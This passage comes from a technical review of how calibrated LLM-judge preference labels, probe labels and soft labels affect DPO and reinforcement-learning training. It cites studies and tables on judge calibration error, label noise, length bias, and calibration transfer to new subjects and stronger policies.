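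The judge's confidence was useful for choosing pairs. After one round of DPO, accuracy was 36% when training used only the 15% of pairs the judge was most confident about, and 32% when it used all of them. Some of that difference may come from training length, since the full set required about seven times as many updates for the same number of passes. In a separate study, people had at most a minute for each comparison and rated their confidence. Training on the most confident 30% of their comparisons produced a better DPO policy than training on the top 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%.

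In September 2026, Mukherjee and Sitaram compared labels more directly by labeling the same pairs with a judge's verdicts, with probes on the judge's activations and with human preferences. They then trained small policies on each set of labels using DPO. The scores are accuracies on held-out human-labeled pairs. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule based only on length.

| Pairs and policy size | Verdicts | Probes | Human labels | Length alone |
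|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 | 0.80 |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.96 |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5B, second judge | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.96 |
| RewardBench 2, 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 | 0.96 |

Probe labels outperformed verdicts in every row, although a repeat of the last comparison showed no difference. On RewardBench 2, the advantage was largest with 256 or 512 training pairs (2.9 points) and fell to 1.1 points with all 1,387. This drop is consistent with additional pairs averaging out some of the verdicts' errors.

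But on these benchmarks, length predicts the human label so well that a policy could score well just by learning a length rule, and none of the policies trained on probe labels beat length alone. The test also measures how well the policies choose between given responses, which is only weak evidence of how well they write. And because the probes often changed which response won, the gains are evidence that the labels were more accurate, not that confidence in the same labels was better calibrated.

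Agnihotri and Kapoor came closer to testing calibration in a November 2026 study of online reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on math problems with rewards from two judges. Both judges started from the same 27-billion-parameter model, but one had an extra output layer trained to give probabilities over a set of options, while the other used ordinary token probabilities. They calibrated both judges on the same 1,024 answers.

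| Reward | Judge's ECE during training | Policy's accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Token-probability judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Specially trained judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | – | 76.9% |

Halving the calibration error came with a gain of 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). There was only one training run per reward, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that developed the better judge. That judge was also slightly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, so even a clear gain would not have shown that calibration was the cause.

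The result is only indirect evidence for offline training. The reinforcement learning method compared eight answers to each problem, and in 57% of the groups, all eight were right or all eight were wrong. In those groups, the policy could learn little about correctness from differences between the judges. DPO, by contrast, uses a target or a weight for every pair.

Theoretical results are most reassuring for random errors. Im and Li analyze training on hard labels for a limited number of steps and measure error as how often the policy's margin has the wrong sign. If the two kinds of examples are well separated in the model's internal representation, the error stays near zero until the flip rate ε approaches one half. If they are poorly separated, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the rDPO bound. Labels sampled from probabilities that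 are uniformly too close to 0.5 behave much like randomly flipped ones.

Im and Li tested this on Llama models with statements about behaviors such as a willingness to remove safety precautions. Accuracy withstood more noise on the better-separated behavior, and an instruction-tuned model tolerated more noise than a base model of the same size. If label flips are independent but their rates differ between pairs, Im and Li expect the average rate to determine the outcome. This tolerance to noise would not protect a policy from a judge's length bias, because the judge would mislabel the same kind of pair every time.

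### A test that changes only the calibration

None of these studies varies the judge's calibration while keeping its verdicts fixed. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) show how to separate the two for digit recognition in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six labels per image, and trained networks on either the full distribution of answers or the majority answer alone. The most likely digit is the same in both kinds of label, so any difference between the networks must come from the soft labels' probabilities.

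Pavlovic and colleagues found that on MNIST images where people disagreed, soft labels raised accuracy from 69.8% to about 74% for one network and from 56.4% to about 61% for another, but made no clear difference for the smallest network. They also tested soft labels that a model had generated for artificial, deliberately ambiguous digits. On about a third of these images, the model's most likely digit was not the one people chose. Networks learned the model's labels easily but did not learn human uncertainty from them.

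The same design would work for preference data. A reward model could define the true preference probabilities, as in Sun and colleagues' comparison of losses, so that t is known for every pair. The experimenter would then change the strengths but never the winners, and train a policy with cDPO on each version:

| Change to the log-odds | Expected result after tuning β |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
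| Multiply by 3, or divide by 3 | Close to the baseline |
| Shuffle the strengths between pairs | Worse than the baseline, and perhaps worse than hard labels |
| Add a length bonus, except where it would change the winner | Longer responses at every β |
| Threshold to hard labels | Worse than the baseline if close calls are common |

Each version needs its own search over β, because otherwise the multiplied labels would look harmful just because they move the policy too far. Plotting reward against KL divergence would make the comparison fair, and running several seeds per setting would show which differences are larger than expected by chance. Running the same versions with GDPO would test whether the only effect of overconfidence is to turn GDPO back into DPO.

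### New prompts and stronger policies

A well-calibrated judge may not stay calibrated on the pairs a developer labels. In the earlier example, the judge gives its favored response 0.7, and people prefer that response 60% of the time if it is longer and 80% if it is shorter. If the developer selects pairs so that the favored response is longer in 80% of them, people prefer it only 64% of the time, but the judge's confidence is still 0.7. Selecting pairs by length, by topic or by which model wrote the responses can cause this problem, but selecting them by p̂ alone would not, because calibration holds separately at each value of p̂.

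*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* proposes choosing pairs on which the judge's bias and the human reward affect the labels differently, so that fitting human and judge labels jointly can separate the two effects. Across 17 judges on Chatbot Arena data, this reduced an estimate of the policy's shortfall by 29.1% on average compared with a similar selection method that ignored the bias.

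New subjects cause a similar problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their two calibration parameters on math answers, then applied them unchanged to other subjects. The table lists each judge's expected calibration error (ECE) before and after calibration.

| Subject | Specially trained judge, before | After | Token-probability judge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
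| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction fitted on math helped the specially trained judge on all four subjects but made the ordinary judge worse on all of them. A correction fitted on one subject can therefore be worse than leaving the probabilities unchanged. Probes that predict the winner transfer even less well. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2 without retraining, its accuracy was 0.29 lower than that of the judge's own verdicts.

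In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, the judge's calibration carried over to a new model's answers. They had calibrated the judge on answers from four other models, yet its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 training steps. The judge overestimated accuracy on harder problems. In a run on only the problems that the starting model usually failed, its average probability of a correct answer was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17.

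In offline preference data, the risk comes when a developer reuses the old calibration on new pairs from an improved policy. If both responses are now good, people's preferences may be closer to even while the judge still responds to the same surface cues. A judge that still outputs 0.8 when the true share has fallen to 0.6 has log-odds 3.4 times too large, and the β that suited the earlier dataset would be too low by that factor. Checking for this requires a small human-labeled sample of the new pairs. On code, refitting the calibration with 100 labels lowered the ECE of Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge from 0.142 to 0.090.
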